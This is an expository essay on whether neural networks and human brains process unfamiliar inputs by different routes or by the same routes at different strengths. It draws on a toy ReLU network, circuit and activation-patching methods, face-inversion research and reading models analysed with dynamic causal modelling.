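# Whether neural networks change processing qualitatively or quantitatively under distribution shift

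## The question and the terms it needs

A neural network is a program in which many simple units pass numbers to one another along weighted connections. Training adjusts the weights until the network turns example inputs into the desired outputs, and afterwards the weights stay fixed. Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs that a network learned from (or that an earlier analysis of it used) and the inputs it now receives. Examples include an image classifier that learned from sharp photographs and now receives blurred ones, and a language model that receives a familiar kind of sentence in unusual wording. An out-of-distribution input is one of a kind that is rare or absent in the training data.

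Researchers usually study distribution shift by measuring how far accuracy falls, but they can also ask how processing inside the network changes. The change is qualitative if unfamiliar inputs activate parts of the network that ordinary inputs leave idle, and quantitative if they activate the usual parts more strongly or weakly. The two terms come from a long debate among psychologists about how people process upside-down faces.

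The answer determines how much of what researchers have learned about a network on ordinary inputs still applies under distribution shift. Their findings hold, at least roughly, if the same parts of the network still do the computation, but if other parts have taken over, the findings describe the wrong parts.

### Why outputs cannot settle it

Qualitative and quantitative changes in processing can produce the same output. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example of identical behaviour from different mechanisms, using two small systems of noisy units. One has units that feed back into each other, and the other is a chain in which signals only run forward. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output after a fixed delay, both systems give the same answers with exactly the same probabilities, so no number of such trials can tell them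 apart. Recording one interior unit distinguishes them at odds of 20 to 1 in about 17 trials.

Trained networks show something similar. In the same work, thirty networks learned to track whether a string of ones and zeros had so far contained an odd or even number of ones, and all thirty reached 100% accuracy. He and colleagues then applied the same criterion to every network to find the smallest set of internal units that carried the answer. That set had two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

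*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on network internals, points out that two models can behave identically even though one relies on features that hold up on new inputs and the other on a brittle shortcut. Without examining the models' internals, nobody can tell which is which until something fails.

These comparisons are between networks, but the same logic applies to distribution shift, where one network is compared with itself on two kinds of input. A drop in accuracy also does little to show whether the change in processing is qualitative or quantitative. A network may misclassify a blurred photograph because its usual signals have become too faint, or because the blur has activated other units that do the job badly.

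### Route change, strength change and role change

A component is any part of a network that an analysis treats as one unit, such as a single neuron or a whole layer. An edge is a connection that carries one component's output to another. The route of an input is the set of components and edges that causally carry its effect to the output. Many units are active on any given input without affecting the output, and the route excludes them.

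Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set out the possibilities for a language model that still solves a task after the wording has changed. The model might reuse the same components, the same components might behave differently, or entirely different components might do the work. (In their own case, the small and much-studied model GPT-2 small, they found mostly reuse.)

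Their scenarios lead to three outcomes. In a route change, different components or edges perform the computation. In a strength change, the same components and edges perform the same functions with larger or smaller signals. In a role change, the same components perform different functions, so it falls somewhere between the other two.

Role change is the hardest of these to define. An attention head is a part of a language model that copies information between positions in a text, each of which holds a token (a word or piece of a word). The head's weights are fixed, but where it copies from depends on the text. A head might copy from the most recent name in ordinary sentences and from the punctuation in odd ones. It is in use both times, but what it contributes differs in kind. Yet an analyst who draws a separate edge for each token position would call the same event a route change, because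 the information now enters along a different edge.

In *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott measured how much attention the heads of several models direct to the immediately preceding token. Trott cautions that this measures only the heads' behaviour, and that finding out what a head is for would take a causal intervention. Trott's main criterion for saying that two mechanisms in different models do the same thing is that knocking out either one should change its model's behaviour in a similar way. This criterion also seems reasonable for judging whether a single component does the same thing on two kinds of input.

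### A network small enough to check by hand

The distinction between route and strength can be defined exactly for networks whose units apply the ReLU (rectified linear unit) function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Each unit therefore works like a gate, open (1) when its incoming sum is positive and closed (0) otherwise.

Lakshminarayanan and Singh (2020), in *Neural Path Features and Neural Path Kernel*, used this to write the output of a whole network as a sum over paths. A path starts at one input, goes through one unit in each layer and ends at the output. For a network without biases, which are constants added to a unit's incoming sum, the formula is:

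output = sum over all paths of (input at the start of the path) × (product of the weights along the path) × (product of the gates along the path)

A path adds its input times its weights to the sum if all its gates are open, and adds nothing if any gate is closed, because its product of gates is then zero. So the route changes between two inputs if they open different gates, and only the strength changes if they open the same gates but the signals running through them differ in size.

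"Strength" here means contribution. It cannot mean weight, because the weights are the same for every input after training. *Deep Gated Networks* (2020), an earlier paper that takes the same path view, uses "strength" differently, for the product of a path's weights, which does not depend on the input.

Now take a network with two inputs and two hidden units:

y = 2·ReLU(x1) + 3·ReLU(x2 − 1)

The −1 is a bias, which the formula above leaves out. The formula can include the bias as a separate path that starts at the hidden unit. *A path-norm toolkit for modern networks* (2023) extends the formula to biases, connections that skip layers, and units that pass on only the largest of several signals. *Convexity in ReLU Neural Networks* (2025) uses the extended formula to write the output of such networks.

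Suppose that the usual input is (1, 0.5).

| Input (x1, x2) | First gate | Second gate | Through the first unit | Through the second unit | Output y |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0.5) | open | closed | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| (4, 0.5) | open | closed | 8 | 0 | 8 |
| (1, 3) | open | open | 2 | 6 | 8 |
| (4, 3) | open | open | 8 | 6 | 14 |

The inputs (4, 0.5) and (1, 3) both raise the output from 2 to 8, so the output alone doesn't show whether the strength or the route changed. With (4, 0.5), the strength changes, because the old path carries four times its usual signal and the second gate stays closed. With (1, 3), the route changes, because the old path carries its usual signal and the second gate opens. The input x2 then adds 3 × 3 = 9 and the bias path adds −1 × 3 = −3, which together account for the increase of 6.

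The input (4, 3) produces both changes at once. This presumably happens often in real networks, so the sensible question is how much of the difference comes from each change.

The input (1, 1.001) opens the second gate too, but only slightly, adding 0.003 to the output. The route has changed according to the definition, but it would be odd to treat the change as significant. So even where "closed" means exactly zero, an analysis has to measure how much a newly open path contributes.

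### The answer depends on the level of description

If we treat the toy network's two hidden units as a single component, the layer contributes 2 on the usual input and 8 on both (4, 0.5) and (1, 3). Both shifts then look like strength changes, and the description no longer shows that the second gate opened. An analyst who asked which input the layer was responding to might instead describe the (1, 3) case as a role change. The same event is therefore a route change at the level of units and either a strength change or a role change at the level of layers, and all of these descriptions are correct.

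The effect is large in language models. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models on six tasks, including addition and multiple-choice questions. For each example, they ranked the model's parts by their estimated effect on the answer and kept the top 10%. They then measured what share of these parts had been selected in at least half of the task's examples. The median share was 88.6% when the parts were attention heads and multilayer perceptron (MLP) blocks. An MLP block is a layer of ordinary neurons that processes each token separately. When the parts were single MLP neurons, the median was 3.9%, with the same models, tasks and scoring method.

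Those examples were all in-distribution instances of the same task, yet nearly every one engaged its own set of neurons. Finding that an unfamiliar input engages different neurons from a familiar one therefore means very little without a baseline for how much the set of neurons differs between two ordinary inputs.

The coarse level has the opposite problem. Li and Subramani found that switching off a task's own heads and blocks reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than switching off those of another task, compared with 29.4 points more for neurons. If every task uses much the same heads and blocks, we would expect them to be in use after a distribution shift too, so finding them there is weak evidence that the computation has stayed the same.

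Attention heads complicate this further because they have no gates that close. A head gives each token a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into shares of attention that add up to 1 by taking the exponential of each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a finite number is always positive, so every token gets a share above zero unless the model's design blocks its position. Researchers therefore have to choose a threshold below which attention counts as "off".

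Suppose an attention head divides its attention between two tokens whose scores differ by 5. The weaker token gets 0.7% of the attention. If the gap shrinks to 3 on an unfamiliar input, the weaker token's share rises to 4.7%. With a threshold of 1%, an edge has switched on and the route has changed, but with a threshold of 5%, the edge stays off.

The choice of threshold also affected the results of He and colleagues, who counted the fewest attention heads that carried the answer with a success rate above a chosen level. Five language models that differed only in their random seeds all needed two heads at one level, but some needed three at 0.95. In one model, the count at 0.95 went from two to three and back again over the second half of training, while accuracy stayed the same. A component that appears or disappears near a threshold may therefore reflect only a tiny change in signal.

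### Circuits, and the tests that researchers run on them

Summing over paths is impractical even for networks that are small by current standards. A fully connected network with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units has 784 million paths. Researchers instead look for a circuit, a sparse subgraph (a small selection of the network's components and edges) that reproduces most of the network's behaviour on a given task. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, every attention head and MLP block adds its output to a shared running total, the residual stream, from which all later parts take their input. Any component can therefore have an edge to any later one, and the circuit is the subset of edges that matter for the task.

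Which components a circuit includes depends partly on the method used to find it. Li and Subramani estimated each component's effect with two methods. On a scale from 0 (no shared components) to 1 (identical circuits), the two methods' circuits for the same task overlapped by 0.23, while the first method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56. A comparison between familiar and unfamiliar inputs therefore has to use the same method for both, or the difference between methods will obscure the effect of the shift.

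Researchers test whether a component matters by intervening on it. Ablation removes a component's or edge's contribution by replacing its signal with zero, its average over many inputs, or its value on another input. If the output gets worse, the component mattered. In the toy network, setting the second unit to zero doesn't change the output on (4, 0.5) but lowers it from 8 to 2 on (1, 3).

In a large network, it is less certain what the result of an intervention means. The replacement value may be one that the rest of the network never received in training, which can break the output for reasons unrelated to the task. Later components also sometimes compensate for the loss of an earlier one, so an important component appears to have no effect. This compensation makes it especially hard to distinguish a change in route from a change in strength, because the intervention itself has changed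 the route.

Activation patching copies an internal signal from one run of the network into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it as three runs:

- The clean run uses the prompt "The Eiffel Tower is in" and stores the signals inside the model.
- The corrupted run uses "The Colosseum is in", to which the right answer is Rome.
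- The patched run repeats the Colosseum prompt, but with one component's signal replaced by the stored signal from the Eiffel Tower run.

If "Paris" becomes more probable in the patched run than in the corrupted run, the patched component carried information about which landmark was in the prompt.

Copying also works in the other direction. In *How to use and interpret activation patching*, Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) use "denoising" for patching clean signals into a corrupted run, which shows what restores the behaviour, and "noising" for patching corrupted signals into a clean run, which shows what breaks it. The two can disagree when a network has redundant components. If two heads carry the same fact and either is enough to produce the answer, patching them one at a time makes both look important under denoising and neither under noising. If the answer needs both heads, both look important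 under noising and neither under denoising. A study that uses only noising can therefore overlook a redundant route that was already active, and then mistake it for a new one if an unfamiliar input weakens the other route.

Faithfulness is a measure of how closely a circuit run alone, with everything outside it ablated, matches the full network. The underlying score is usually a logit difference, which expresses on a logarithmic scale how much more probable the model makes the right word than a particular wrong one. Nainani and colleagues divide the circuit's score by the full model's score. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, first subtract what is left when the whole circuit is ablated too:

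faithfulness = (circuit − ablated model) / (full model − ablated model)

If the full model scores 4, the ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.4, the plain ratio is 0.85 and the corrected one 0.8. With either formula, 1 means the circuit matches the full model. Values above 1 are possible but don't indicate a better circuit. Nainani and colleagues got them on reworded sentences because the ablations had cut connections that favour the wrong name in the full model.

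A transfer test takes a circuit found on one kind of input and runs it on another. In the toy network, the circuit for the usual input (1, 0.5) is the first hidden unit alone. On (4, 0.5), this circuit and the full network both output 8, so the circuit's faithfulness is 1. On (1, 3), the circuit outputs 2 and the full network outputs 8, so its faithfulness is 0.25. The test thus distinguishes two cases in which the full network gives the same output, but only when each unit counts as a separate component. If the whole layer is one component, the circuit is the whole layer and passes in both cases.

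Rai and colleagues tested circuit transfer between 136 pairs of prompt sets in three language models. Each pair shared a task but differed in complexity, sentence structure or subject matter. They counted a transfer as failed only if the transferred circuit fell short of the new prompts' own circuit by more than measurement noise. Circuits transferred in both directions in 43 pairs, in one direction in 86 and in neither direction in 7.

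As Rai and colleagues argue, the seven pairs with no transfer are the strongest evidence of different mechanisms within one task. The 86 one-way pairs are harder to interpret, because one mechanism may include the other, or the two may share only some parts. The loss of faithfulness can still be large. In one task, the model is given a list of objects in boxes and must say what a certain box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the circuit for questions about the first object had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions and 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

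Success in a transfer test is also ambiguous, because a single circuit can contain more than one mechanism. Rai and colleagues extracted one circuit from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct using an even mix of addition problems and box questions. It scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the box questions. But the circuit extracted from addition alone scored −0.17 on the box questions, and the circuit extracted from the box questions alone scored 0.12 on addition. A circuit extracted from a broad set of prompts may therefore contain two mechanisms, and it will pass a transfer test even if familiar inputs use one and unfamiliar inputs use the other.

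## Upside-down faces in people and in trained networks

The debate about upside-down faces goes back to 1969, when the psychologist Robert Yin found that most things, such as houses and aeroplanes, are somewhat harder to recognise upside down, but faces are much harder. This extra difficulty with faces is called the face inversion effect. Many behavioural studies have since replicated it, according to *From upright to upside-down presentation* (Jemel, Coutya and colleagues, 2009). An inverted face has the same features as an upright one, but people rarely see faces upside down, so it is a natural example of an out-of-distribution input.

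### Two accounts of the effect

According to the qualitative account, people perceive an upright face as a whole, including the spacing of its features, but examine an upside-down face part by part, which implies a change of route or role. According to the quantitative account, people process both faces in the same way but extract less information from the upside-down one, which implies a change of strength.

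Much of the evidence for the qualitative account comes from effects that shrink or disappear under inversion. A photograph of a face looks grotesque if the eyes and mouth are turned upside down within it, but much less so when the whole photograph is upside down. *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks* lists this "Thatcher illusion" among the reasons to believe in a qualitative change. People also remember a part of a face much better when they see it within the whole face than alone. *Why does picture-plane inversion sometimes dissociate perception of features and spacing* (2009) notes that this happens with upright faces but not inverted ones.

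People may not be able to rely on the parts instead, though. Cottrell, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *A Novel Explanation of the Inverted Face Effect*, point out that eyes, noses and mouths also normally appear one way up, so inversion should make the parts unfamiliar too. Anyone examining the parts of an upside-down Thatcher face should also notice that the eyes and mouth are the opposite way up from the rest of the face.

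*Inversion Leads to Quantitative, Not Qualitative, Changes in Face Processing* (Sekuler, Gaspar and colleagues, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on the quantitative side. Seven observers identified which of two faces they had just seen under random visual noise. The noise sometimes made one face look more like the other, so averaging it over 10,000 trials per condition showed which pixels influenced each observer's answers.

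Observers needed 53% more contrast to reach the same accuracy with inverted faces, but the maps showed them using the same region. About 75% of the influential pixels for upright faces and 77% of those for inverted faces lay around the eyes and eyebrows, which covered only 12.6% of the picture. Observers used these pixels more effectively in upright faces, for which their maps correlated 1.72 times as strongly with the best possible strategy.

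This is good evidence that inversion did not make observers use a different part of the face. It is weaker evidence about how the brain processed the information, because two different processes can both use information from the eyes. The eyes and eyebrows were also where the two faces differed most, so any sensible strategy would have concentrated on them. Sekuler and colleagues estimated that nonlinear processes, which their maps could not capture, contributed about equally at both orientations, but they accepted that the processes might differ between orientations. Rossion (2008), in *Picture-plane inversion leads to qualitative changes of face perception*, argued that such evidence does not rule out the qualitative view. In Rossion's explanation, inversion disrupts the ability to perceive several features at once, and judgements of spacing suffer most because they always involve at least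 two features.

Brain damage is closer to an ablation, although injuries don't remove exactly one component. People with object agnosia, who have lost much of their ability to recognise objects, processed upright faces well but had problems with inverted ones, according to *Orientation-invariance of individual differences in three face processing tasks*. This suggests that people use object-processing machinery for inverted faces that they don't need for upright ones, which would be a route change.

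Inverting a face may also change processing both qualitatively and quantitatively. Matsuyoshi, Morita and colleagues (2015), in *Dissociable Cortical Pathways for Qualitative and Quantitative Mechanisms*, scanned 20 people while they memorised faces, and analysed the scans with dynamic causal modelling, which compares hypotheses about how brain regions influence one another. With upright faces, visual and face-selective areas suppressed their connections to an area that processes objects. With inverted faces they did not, and their connections to an area associated with visual working memory grew stronger. Both orientations also engaged a common face network, in which the strength of one connection correlated with the behavioural inversion effect. This resembles the toy network's response to (4, 3), where a new path opened while the old one carried a stronger signal.

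### Rotating the face step by step

Researchers have also tried to decide between the accounts by rotating faces a little at a time. If people switch from wholes to parts, their performance should change abruptly at some angle, but if a single process becomes less efficient, performance should decline steadily. Jemel and colleagues review earlier experiments that found evidence of both patterns. In one, Thatcher faces switched between looking grotesque and looking normal at 97° or 118°, depending on the direction of the change, whereas others found that performance declined linearly with rotation.

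Jemel and colleagues applied the test to electrical activity in the brain. Fifteen people saw 60 faces and 60 houses, each at eight angles (0°, 22.5°, 45°, 67.5°, 90°, 112.5°, 157.5° and 180°), and pressed a button to indicate which they saw, while 58 scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. The main measure was the N170, a negative voltage peak about 170 milliseconds after a picture appears. *Brain Signals of Face Processing as Revealed by Event-Related Potentials* (Olivares, Iglesias and colleagues, 2015) describes it as reliably larger for faces than for most other objects.

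Rotating the houses had no effect on the N170. When the faces were rotated, the N170 grew larger up to 90°, dipped at 112.5° and then stayed roughly level. Its delay also increased up to about 112.5° and then levelled off. A straight line accounted for 40.7% of the variance in peak size, and curved trends accounted for another 44.5%. The break was about where the qualitative account predicts, but there was also a steady trend.

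To test whether different brain regions were responsible before and after the break, Jemel and colleagues modelled the N170 as coming from two pairs of sources, one in the fusiform gyrus and one in the middle occipital gyrus. Sources in these two areas fitted the recordings at every angle. The activity of three of the four sources changed significantly with rotation, peaking at 90° and dropping sharply at 112.5°. Jemel and colleagues concluded that the same mechanisms may operate at all angles, but nonlinearly.

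Three limitations make the source analysis less decisive. Olivares and colleagues explain that different arrangements of sources can produce the same voltages on the scalp. Jemel and colleagues fixed the position of the fusiform pair while fitting the other pair, so their model could not have shown the fusiform sources moving. Each region also contains many neurons, so a switch from one group to another within a region would look like a change in strength.

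Magnetic recordings of brain activity, however, suggest that inversion changes processing qualitatively. *Spatio-temporal dynamics and laterality effects of face inversion* describes a left-hemisphere response at about 180 milliseconds that only inverted faces produced, and interprets it as the recruitment of a second processing route.

The experiment was also limited by its easy task, telling faces from houses. Accuracy stayed at about 94% regardless of rotation, and response times changed similarly for faces and houses. The experiment therefore did not measure how much harder it is to recognise individual people upside down, which is the effect that makes inverted faces interesting.

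### Why the shape of the curve does not settle it

Even a perfect measurement of the curve would leave the question open. Suppose that whole-face processing gives 95% accuracy and part-based processing gives 65%. If people use the first on a share of trials that falls evenly from 1 at 0° to 0 at 180°, then:

accuracy = share × 95% + (1 − share) × 65%

Now suppose instead that there is one process, and its accuracy simply falls evenly from 95% to 65%. In a third case there is again one process, with a signal that falls evenly from 10 to 0, but its accuracy depends on whether the signal is above or below a soft threshold of 5:

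accuracy = 65% + 30% / (1 + e^(−2 × (signal − 5)))

| Rotation | Two processes in a changing mix | One process, steady decline | One process with a threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 45° | 87.5% | 87.5% | 94.8% |
| 90° | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| 135° | 72.5% | 72.5% | 65.2% |
| 180° | 65% | 65% | 65% |

The first two columns of accuracies are identical, although people switch between processes in one and never do in the other. Averaging can also hide a switch, because if each person switches abruptly but at a different angle, the group's average declines gradually. The last column drops sharply around 90° even though it involves only one process.

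Jemel and colleagues themselves made the point about breaks, which is why they looked for the sources. They cite recordings from face-selective cells in monkeys. The cells' firing fell by half when a face was 45° or 90° from their preferred orientation and reached its baseline at 135°, so individual cells can respond nonlinearly to steady rotation. They also raise the possibility that sideways faces are the hardest, because their features lie side by side, while those of an inverted face are still stacked vertically, though in reverse order.

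A single process might also fail abruptly because part of its input disappears. In *Re-Modeling the Inverted Face Effect for Unfamiliar Faces*, Cottrell and Kapoor (2025) transform the image before it reaches an ordinary network. Rotating a face then moves its features up or down an internal map, as they propose happens in the visual cortex. The map does not wrap around, so features eventually fall off the edge. The later processing could therefore stay the same and still lose a feature at a particular angle.

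### Networks that learn to recognise faces

Researchers can test this more directly in artificial networks, because they can choose the training data and record the activity of every unit. Most of this work uses convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors across the whole image and combine the results over many layers.

Dobs, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral signatures of face perception emerge in deep neural networks*, found an inversion effect in networks trained to identify individual faces, but not in those trained to classify objects. Object networks that were also trained to detect faces, with a matched amount of face experience, did not show the effect either. A network trained on inverted faces showed the reverse effect, and one trained to tell cars apart did worse on inverted cars. The effect seems to depend on learning to distinguish individuals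 in one orientation, not on anything peculiar to faces.

Tian, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *The Face Inversion Effect in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, separated the effect of training from that of design. They took two standard network designs, each with a face-trained and an object-trained version, and retrained only the final layer to recognise 30 people and 30 cups. Only the two face-trained versions showed the inversion effect.

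Some evidence conflicts with these findings. *Face processing emerges from object-trained convolutional neural networks* (2024) reports inversion effects in networks pretrained on objects, slightly smaller than those in people. That work began with telling faces from objects, whereas Dobs and Tian and their colleagues studied identity, which may explain part of the disagreement.

Guy, Rosemblaum and Yovel (2026) ran the largest of these experiments, reported in *Experience Alone Can Generate Human Face Specialization*. They trained 1,224 networks on different numbers of upright faces and measured how well each network distinguished pairs of photographs of the same person from pairs of different people, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The advantage for upright over inverted faces was 0.001 in networks with fewer than 10 training images, 0.018 with hundreds, 0.089 with thousands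 and 0.18 with tens of thousands. Nearly all of this growth came from better performance on upright faces, while performance on inverted ones levelled off early.

These results show that training can produce the inversion effect without a built-in face system. Guy and colleagues compared the networks' final representations of each pair, which measures performance but doesn't show how a trained network processes an inverted face.

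### Evidence from inside the networks

Tian and colleagues examined internal activity as well as classifications. VGG-Face, a network trained on faces, classified 83% of inverted faces as cups, while AlexNet, trained on objects, classified 99.7% of them as faces. In the first of VGG-Face's last three layers, the activity patterns for inverted faces correlated at 0.66 with those for cups and at −0.04 with those for upright faces. Tian and colleagues concluded that VGG-Face represents inverted faces as objects, and took this as support for the qualitative account.

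The measurements do not fully support that conclusion. VGG-Face had learned only faces before the final layer was retrained, so it had no separate object-processing route that could have handled inverted faces. Cups and inverted faces may produce similar activity because neither activates the detectors for upright faces.

The correlations rule out the simplest change in strength, in which inversion weakens every unit's response by the same proportion. Correlation ignores overall size, so the patterns for the same face upright and inverted would then correlate perfectly. But unequal changes in strength can reduce the correlation without involving any new units. If three units respond with 6, 4 and 2 to an upright face and with 1, 2 and 3 to the same face inverted, the correlation is −1 even though the same units are active both times. The baseline for comparison is also low, since the patterns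 for upright faces of different people correlated at only 0.27 with one another.

These similarities can be poor predictors of the network's output. In the final layer, inverted faces correlated more with upright faces (0.21) than with cups (−0.05), even though the network classified most of the inverted faces as cups.

Other studies have compared how selected units respond to upright and inverted faces. *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network* compares the response strength of the two most face-selective channels (sets of units that apply the same detector). This can show whether those channels respond differently to inverted faces, but not whether the network relies on other channels instead. *A specialized face-processing model inspired by the organization of monkey face patches* reports that inversion moved the representations of different people closer together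 in the model's face-specific layer, but not significantly in an earlier one. This fits the quantitative account, in which the same units distinguish people less well, but the measure covers a whole layer and cannot show which units the output depends on.

These internal measurements record activity but don't establish which units cause the answer. The best way to find out would be to study a network with separate face and object parts. MIT News' *An optimized solution for face recognition* describes one in which this division emerged during training. Researchers could ablate the object part and test how well the network identifies people. If accuracy fell for inverted faces but not for upright ones, the network would resemble the patients with object agnosia, and the case for a route change would be strong. If accuracy fell only when the face part was ablated, and did so at both orientations,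 a change in that part's strength or role would be more likely.

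## Reading real and invented words: comparing models of brain connectivity

Readers of English can usually pronounce the invented word "blicket" the first time they see it. Its parts are familiar and only their combination is new, unlike an upside-down face. Psychologists disagree about whether people read invented words using the same mental processes as real ones. Each side has built a working computer model of its account, which makes this dispute more precise than the one about faces. Brain researchers have studied the question with dynamic causal modelling, the method that Matsuyoshi and colleagues applied to inverted faces.

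### Two computer models of reading

English spelling is only partly regular. "Mint" follows the usual correspondences between letters and sounds, but "pint", an exception word, does not. Someone who knew only the correspondences would rhyme "pint" with "mint". But readers need the correspondences to pronounce an invented word such as "rint", which would not be in a memorized list of whole words.

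The dual-route theory assumes that a lexical route looks up the pronunciation of known words, while a non-lexical route converts letters into sounds by rule. Max Coltheart and colleagues turned this theory into the dual-route cascaded model, described in *DRC* (2001). Its two routes work simultaneously on every string of letters. The lexical route stays active for an invented word but has no entry for it, so the rules have to supply the pronunciation.

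Much of the support for two routes comes from reading disorders. *Why is nonword reading so variable in adult skilled readers?* describes people with phonological dyslexia, who have particular trouble with invented words, and people with surface dyslexia, who can still read invented words but have trouble with real ones. It is hard to see how damage to a single reading mechanism could produce both patterns.

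Plaut, McClelland and colleagues (1996), in *Understanding Normal and Impaired Word Reading*, defended a connectionist model, a trained neural network that uses the same units and connections for regular words, exception words and invented words. A 1989 predecessor had learned to read real words but pronounced invented ones badly. Supporters of two-route models took this as a sign that no single system could do both.

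The fault may have come from how the 1989 network coded letters. It coded each letter together with its neighbours, so the L in "log" and the L in "glad" activated different units, and the network had to learn the sound of L separately for each context. Plaut, McClelland and Seidenberg (1995), in *Reading Exception Words and Pseudowords*, instead used one unit for each letter or letter group in the opening consonants, the vowel and the closing consonants. Their network had 108 input units, 100 hidden units and 57 output units for sounds. They trained two copies with different starting weights on about 3,000 one-syllable words, and the copies averaged 99.9% correct on those words.

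They then compared the networks with people on invented words from earlier experiments. The scores are the percentages of regular pronunciations:

| Reader | Invented words based on regular words ("hean") | Invented words based on exception words ("heaf") | A separate list ("frane") |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 93.8% | 78.3% | 88.6% |
| 1989 network | 60.5% | 53.5% | 51.0% |
| 1995 networks | 94.2% | 69.8% | 88.8% |

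The new networks matched people on two lists but scored lower on the list of invented words based on exceptions. A "regular" pronunciation is a doubtful standard for that list, because it requires "grook" to have the vowel of "boot", although 11 of the 12 real words ending in "-ook" have the vowel of "took". When Plaut and colleagues also accepted any pronunciation found in a real word with the same ending, people scored 95.9% and the networks 97.7%. Regular pronunciations would be an even poorer test of the dual-route model, because its rules produce them by design.

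To test whether the 1995 networks had divided themselves into two routes during training, Plaut and colleagues removed hidden units one at a time. For each unit, they counted how many of 48 exception words and 48 invented words had a clearly larger error without it. If the network had split, units that mattered for many exception words should have mattered for few invented ones. Instead, the two counts tended to rise together, with a correlation of 0.40.

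This ablation is evidence against a route change, but it doesn't rule out a partial division of labour. With a correlation of 0.40, some units could still mainly serve one kind of word, and removing units one at a time can miss redundant ones.

The connectionist account is not strictly a one-route account either. In the 1996 simulations, damaging a network that only converted spelling into sound only partly accounted for surface dyslexia. Plaut and colleagues matched the disorder more closely with a network that had learned to pronounce words with support from their meanings. They concluded that sound and meaning both contribute to reading, in varying degrees, with no sharp boundary between rules and exceptions.

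Both theories therefore expect real and invented words to engage partly different areas of the brain. *Framing effects reveal discrete lexical-semantic and sublexical procedures in reading*, a brain-imaging study, found such differences but acknowledged that they favoured neither theory. Knowing which areas are active is not enough to decide between the theories, so researchers have turned to the connections between areas.

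### Dynamic causal modelling step by step

The simplest measure of connection is functional connectivity, a statistical dependence such as a correlation between the activity of two brain areas. A correlation may arise because one area influences the other or because a third area influences both. Effective connectivity is the influence of one area on another, estimated under a causal model. Dynamic causal modelling (DCM) estimates it from brain recordings, most often from functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which tracks changes in blood oxygen.

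A researcher begins by choosing a few regions and drawing the possible connections between them. The standard equation then describes how activity changes over time:

dx/dt = (A + Σ uⱼBⱼ)x + Cu

Here x lists the activity of the regions, and dx/dt is the rate at which it changes. The inputs u describe the experiment, and each is typically 1 while its condition applies and 0 otherwise. The remaining terms are the quantities to estimate:

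- A contains the baseline strength of each connection, which applies in every condition.
- Bⱼ contains the amount that condition j adds to or subtracts from each connection.
- C contains the direct effects of the inputs on regions, such as the effect of printed letters on a visual area.

Suppose that a visual area V sends signals to a frontal area P, and that invented words strengthen the connection:

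dV/dt = word − V

dP/dt = (0.4 + 0.2 × invented) × V − P

The input "word" is 1 while any string is on the screen, and "invented" is 1 only if the string is an invented word. The terms −V and −P make activity die away when its source stops. If the string stays on the screen, activity settles where both rates of change are zero. V is then 1 for either kind of word, while P is 0.4 for a real word and 0.6 for an invented one. In the general equation, 0.4 is part of A, 0.2 is part of B, and the effect of the string on V is part of C.

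The scanner measures V and P only indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. *Disentangling causal webs in the brain using functional Magnetic Resonance Imaging* (Bielczyk, Uithol and colleagues, 2017) reports that these changes peak 3 to 6 seconds after neurons fire, and that the delay varies between regions and people. DCM therefore includes a second model that converts neural activity into a predicted fMRI signal. An algorithm compares the prediction with the recording, adjusts the parameters of both models and repeats this until the result stops improving. It also takes account of priors, which specify the parameter values the researcher considers plausible before seeing the data.

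A connection in such a model isn't necessarily a direct nerve pathway, because the influence may pass through regions that the researcher left out. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2018) point out in *Cognitive computational neuroscience* that most of this work uses the average activity of each region and does not capture the information that regions exchange. Researchers could therefore miss a change in a region's role if its average activity stayed the same.

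### Writing the hypotheses as rival models

To compare a strength change with a route change, we can add another frontal area, Q, to the example. In one model, both kinds of word use the connections to P and Q, and word type only alters the strength of those connections. In the other, real words use the connection to P and invented words use the connection to Q. The inputs "real" and "invented" show which kind of word is on the screen.

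| Connection | Model with shared routes | Model with separate routes |
|---|---|---|
| V to P | a₁ + b₁ × invented | b₃ × real |
| V to Q | a₂ + b₂ × invented | b₄ × invented |

The terms a₁ and a₂ are baseline strengths from A, and the b terms are condition effects from B. Both models must include all three regions, even if Q plays little part in one hypothesis, because they have to explain the same recordings.

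The shared model becomes equivalent to the separate one when a₂ is 0 and b₁ is −a₁, because real words then reach only P and invented words reach only Q. Its best fit can therefore never be worse than the separate model's. Comparing fit alone would not favour separate routes even if they existed, so the comparison has to penalise the shared model's extra flexibility.

### Model evidence and Bayes factors

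Model evidence does this. It is the probability of the recorded data under a model, averaged over all the parameter values the model's priors allow. Suppose a rigid model can produce 10 different recordings, all equally likely, and a flexible one can produce 200, also equally likely. If both sets include the actual recording, its probability is 1/10 under the rigid model and 1/200 under the flexible one. Both models can fit the recording perfectly, but the evidence favours the rigid one by a factor of 20.

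In DCM, this average is too difficult to calculate exactly, so researchers use an approximation to its logarithm called the negative free energy:

log evidence ≈ accuracy − complexity

Accuracy measures how well the predicted signals match the recorded ones. *Neurostimulation improves reading and alters communication within reading networks in dyslexia* explains that complexity measures how far the fitted parameters have moved from their prior expectations. An extra connection therefore raises the evidence only if it increases accuracy more than it increases complexity.

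Suppose the shared model has an accuracy of −200 and a complexity of 12, while the separate model has an accuracy of −201 and a complexity of 8. The log evidence is −212 for the shared model and −209 for the separate one, so the comparison favors the separate model even though it fits slightly worse.

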